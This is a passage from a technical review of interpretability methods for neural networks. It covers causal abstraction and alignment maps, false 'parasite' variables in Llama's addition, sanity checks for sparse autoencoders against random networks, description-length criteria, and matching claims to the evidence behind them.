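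Many of these explanations may differ only slightly, for example by one neuron. XOR also has just four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

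In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a given algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from animal psychology. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results.

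Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for this task. For the first pair, *x₁* and *x₂*, one neuron computes ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) and another computes ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*). Both outputs are zero only if the objects match. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and later layers compare the results.

To test whether the network follows the algorithm, a researcher swaps activations between inputs. Suppose the first pair matches in one input and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher replaces the values of the second pair's two neurons with their values from an input where both pairs match. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "yes", and the network's answer does. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

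Trained networks are rarely this tidy. An earlier study of a network trained on the same task could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but it found a match after rotating the space of activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's, then measures how often they agree on new examples.

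A perfect test score does not make the match between a network and an algorithm unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can connect the two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not, in general, show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

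### A map that can match anything

The result also depends on how flexible the map is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with an unrestricted map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
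- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activations, the map can in effect look up the algorithm's answer after each swap and supply activations that make the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, so the match reveals little about the network.

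The last assumption excludes untrained networks, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested those by experiment. They used the Mary-and-John task, an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order in which the names appear, and a reversible neural network as the flexible map. The map matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although these models never learn the task.

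The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. On the task with two pairs, the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the third when the maps were linear, but that difference disappeared with flexible maps.

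The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but does not guarantee that a researcher can find one or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their map on names outside its training data, it scored poorly. Another algorithm for the task with two pairs never scored much above 50%, even with a flexible map.

The usual response is to restrict the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant concept linearly, but they have no general rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. Geiger and colleagues count even an unrestricted match as "carrying out an algorithm" in a minimal sense, because it gives the researcher control over the network, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

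Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two internal parts. One part checks whether the first pair matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but the result of that check can be calculated from the outputs of the two parts, so a suitable map turns this circuit into the original algorithm. To change only the result for the first pair, a researcher would have to replace the calculations in both parts. Geiger and colleagues expect such a match to be a poor guide to behavior on new inputs if the map has little to do with how the system works.

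### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working variable.

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. One direction, *c*, is 1 when the units digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Another direction, *s*, is normally 0 and shifts the answer by its value. A researcher describes the same activations with the coordinates *c* and *w* = *s* − 10*c*, then swaps *c* between two inputs while keeping *w* fixed.

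| Input | *c* | *w* | *s* = *w* + 10*c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with *c* from 18 + 11 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 81 |
| 18 + 11, with *c* from 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 39 |

The answers change exactly as they would if *c* were the carried 1 in school arithmetic. But the network never uses *c*, and the link to *s* exists only in the researcher's coordinates.

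Something similar seems to happen in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. A benchmark had included the hypothesis that the model might carry a 1 in this way, but rotations failed to find the variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a variable after adding a small linear map that acted on only two of the rotated coordinates. When they deleted the plane of these two coordinates, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop does not prove that the model ignores the plane.

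The shape of the activations is further evidence. Within the plane, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In a genuine case, where the subject's number determines the verb's, the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the answer could line up. The same kind of map also matched Pythia-1B to a deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

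### Removing units together and redrawing them

Some checks test the choice of units. One compares the effect of removing several units together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A difference can show that the researcher has split a joint computation into separate units, as it did for the eight first-layer heads in Pythia-1B. The check cannot detect a function that several units share additively, because the two figures then match.

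The losses from removing parts one at a time can also add up to the loss from removing them together because interactions cancel. Suppose an output of 2 comes from two pairs of parts that contribute 1 each. Either part of the first pair is enough for its contribution, while the second pair needs both of its parts. Removing the parts one at a time causes losses of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. Removing all four together also causes a loss of 2, so the parts look independent, although those within each pair interact. Testing each pair separately would reveal these interactions. In larger groups, an optimiser that searches for harmful combinations, like the one used in parameter decomposition, can find interactions that a few planned removals miss.

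Changing the units of an explanation tests whether its conclusion depends on how finely the researcher divided the input. For example, explanations based on text boxes conflicted with those based on superpixels about the identification codes on scanned documents. The conflict is a warning, but it does not show which grouping to trust. Researchers can find that out by covering the codes and measuring how much accuracy falls.

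Agreement between groupings is weaker evidence than it seems that the structure belongs to the network, because the groupings can all miss the same thing. For example, every division of a photograph into regions misses its sepia tone, which covers the whole image. Repeating the analysis with a new random seed has a similar limitation, because a strongly biased method can return the same wrong units every time.

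### Networks with random weights

A method that detects learned structure should find less of it in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions:

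- the model before any training
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, with the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for tokens left in place

They also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model described the latent from texts that activated it, then judged whether marked tokens in other texts fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the scores with random token vectors were near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. In small models the trained version did better, which agrees with a 2023 study of one-layer transformers.

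Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the latents from trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to stay low, which suggests that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A description of such a latent, such as "fires on the word Tuesday", is accurate and easy to score even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. The study therefore undermines the average score as evidence of learning, but it does not show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it does.

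Heap and colleagues also note, as a possible defence of the method, that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of text, and that the autoencoder may describe this computation correctly. The result may also be specific to language. In a 2024 study of models that play chess, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

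In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the direction each latent writes had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For Gemma-2-2B, this version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinarily trained autoencoder, and the descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well as the ordinarily trained autoencoder at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

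But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, and in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions almost every other direction is nearly perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58% and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60, while the score for predicting a concept from a single latent stayed at 0.70. That last score is the least useful of the four, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

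### Data and models with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in real text probably are, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

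Reconstruction scores alone would not have revealed these failures. But these activations, like Chanin's artificial ones, consist of separate directions, and a language model may not store all its concepts that way.

Researchers can also know a network's task without knowing its mechanism. Everyone agrees that the small networks of Méloux and colleagues compute XOR, but not on how they do it. A network built by hand, such as the one that compares two pairs, has a known mechanism. But it may be much easier to explain than a trained network, so success on it is only a minimum requirement.

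### Interventions that the fit did not use

If a researcher trains an alignment map on certain swaps, success on similar swaps is weak evidence that the structure belongs to the network. New inputs are a better test, and the flexible map failed it when the names were unfamiliar. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as when prices were in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

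The false carry variable passed this test, since it worked on additions that were not used to fit the map. Deleting the plane, a different kind of intervention, raised the suspicion. Researchers can also try to match the network to an algorithm that it almost certainly doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that maps of the same kind could use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten. If a search can fit such a rule, its success with a plausible rule is only weak evidence that the network uses the plausible one.

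A failed intervention can also mislead if it creates activations that never occur in normal operation, as replacing activations with their average sometimes does.

### The shortest faithful description

These checks can eliminate explanations, but several may remain. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the one with the shortest description. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which here measures the total

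L(explanation) + L(network's behaviour | explanation)

in bits. The first term is the length of the explanation. The second is the length of the corrections needed to get from the explanation to what the network does. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and then look for the shortest explanation within it.

The length of an explanation can be divided into the length of a description, which covers the parts and how they connect, and the length of a translation, which puts the parts into terms a person understands. Splitting a part into smaller ones is worthwhile if it shortens the description by at least as much as it lengthens the translation.

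This criterion gives layers no special status. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a computation spread over several layers can often be rewritten with fewer, and vice versa, so the number of layers is partly an implementation choice. They also cite circuits that cross layers, and conclude that the basic units of computation are "functional, not architectural". This is a good reason not to assume that layers are the right units. But if researchers compare only the final outputs, as Gauderis and colleagues allow in practice, a rewritten network could match the original while computing its answers differently. The comparison would have to include intermediate results to show how the original network works.

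The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. XOR can be computed as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". With the gates AND, OR and NOT, the first version takes four gates and the second takes five. If the only gates are OR and "this without that", the first still takes four but the second takes three. Changing the language therefore changes which version is shorter, and neither result shows which method a particular network uses. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

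Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that how hard the translation is depends on the reader. They guarantee that shorter descriptions are easier to understand if the researcher chooses a language in which easier explanations have shorter descriptions. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing that language.

Description length helps guard against overly flexible maps if the researcher counts the map as part of the explanation. For example, an eight-layer neural network that translates activations into a one-variable algorithm makes the explanation long. Description length helps less with the carry variable in Llama, because the map there adds only a two-by-two table of numbers to a rotation, so the false explanation is barely longer than a genuine one would be.

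### Units for a purpose

A different view is that the right units depend on what someone wants to do with them. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which several incompatible explanations are acceptable if they let people predict or control the network well enough for their purpose. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that a good explanation suits the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it.

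On this view, Llama's carry variable is a good unit for an engineer who wants to change the tens digit of an answer, because swapping it does so, but not for someone who wants to know which parts the model needs for addition, because deleting it makes almost no difference. Both judgements are correct even if the model has no single true decomposition.

This doesn't make the choice of units arbitrary, because once the purpose is fixed, the network determines whether a unit serves it. The danger is that a researcher shows that a unit serves one purpose and then recommends it for another. Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to judging explanations only by practical success. Most users need a method to work under new conditions, and success on a benchmark does not show when it will.

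### Claims that match the evidence

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed judging a claim by the kind of evidence behind it. They use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates three kinds of question, and apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: can a researcher predict refusal from a layer's activations? If so, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it.
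- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the change works under the tested conditions, but it may fail against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
- Counterfactual: would a particular change have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered? A positive answer applies to that request and may not extend to others.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support a claim further down the list. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often make the stronger claim anyway.

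| Method | Common claim | What the usual evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The latents are the model's own concepts | A few directions at a time can reconstruct the activations |
| Automatic description | The latent stands for the concept named | The description predicts when the latent fires |
| Circuit search | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

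For the carry variable, the swaps support the claim that changing one coordinate shifts the answer by ten on prompts like those tested, but not the claim that Llama uses this coordinate when it adds. This criterion would have prevented the mistake without any new experiment, but it is a rule about wording, so it does not help a researcher choose between two explanations that both make suitably modest claims.

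To choose between explanations, a researcher needs evidence on which they differ. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder cannot separate the two, and the researcher has to find texts in which one changes without the other.
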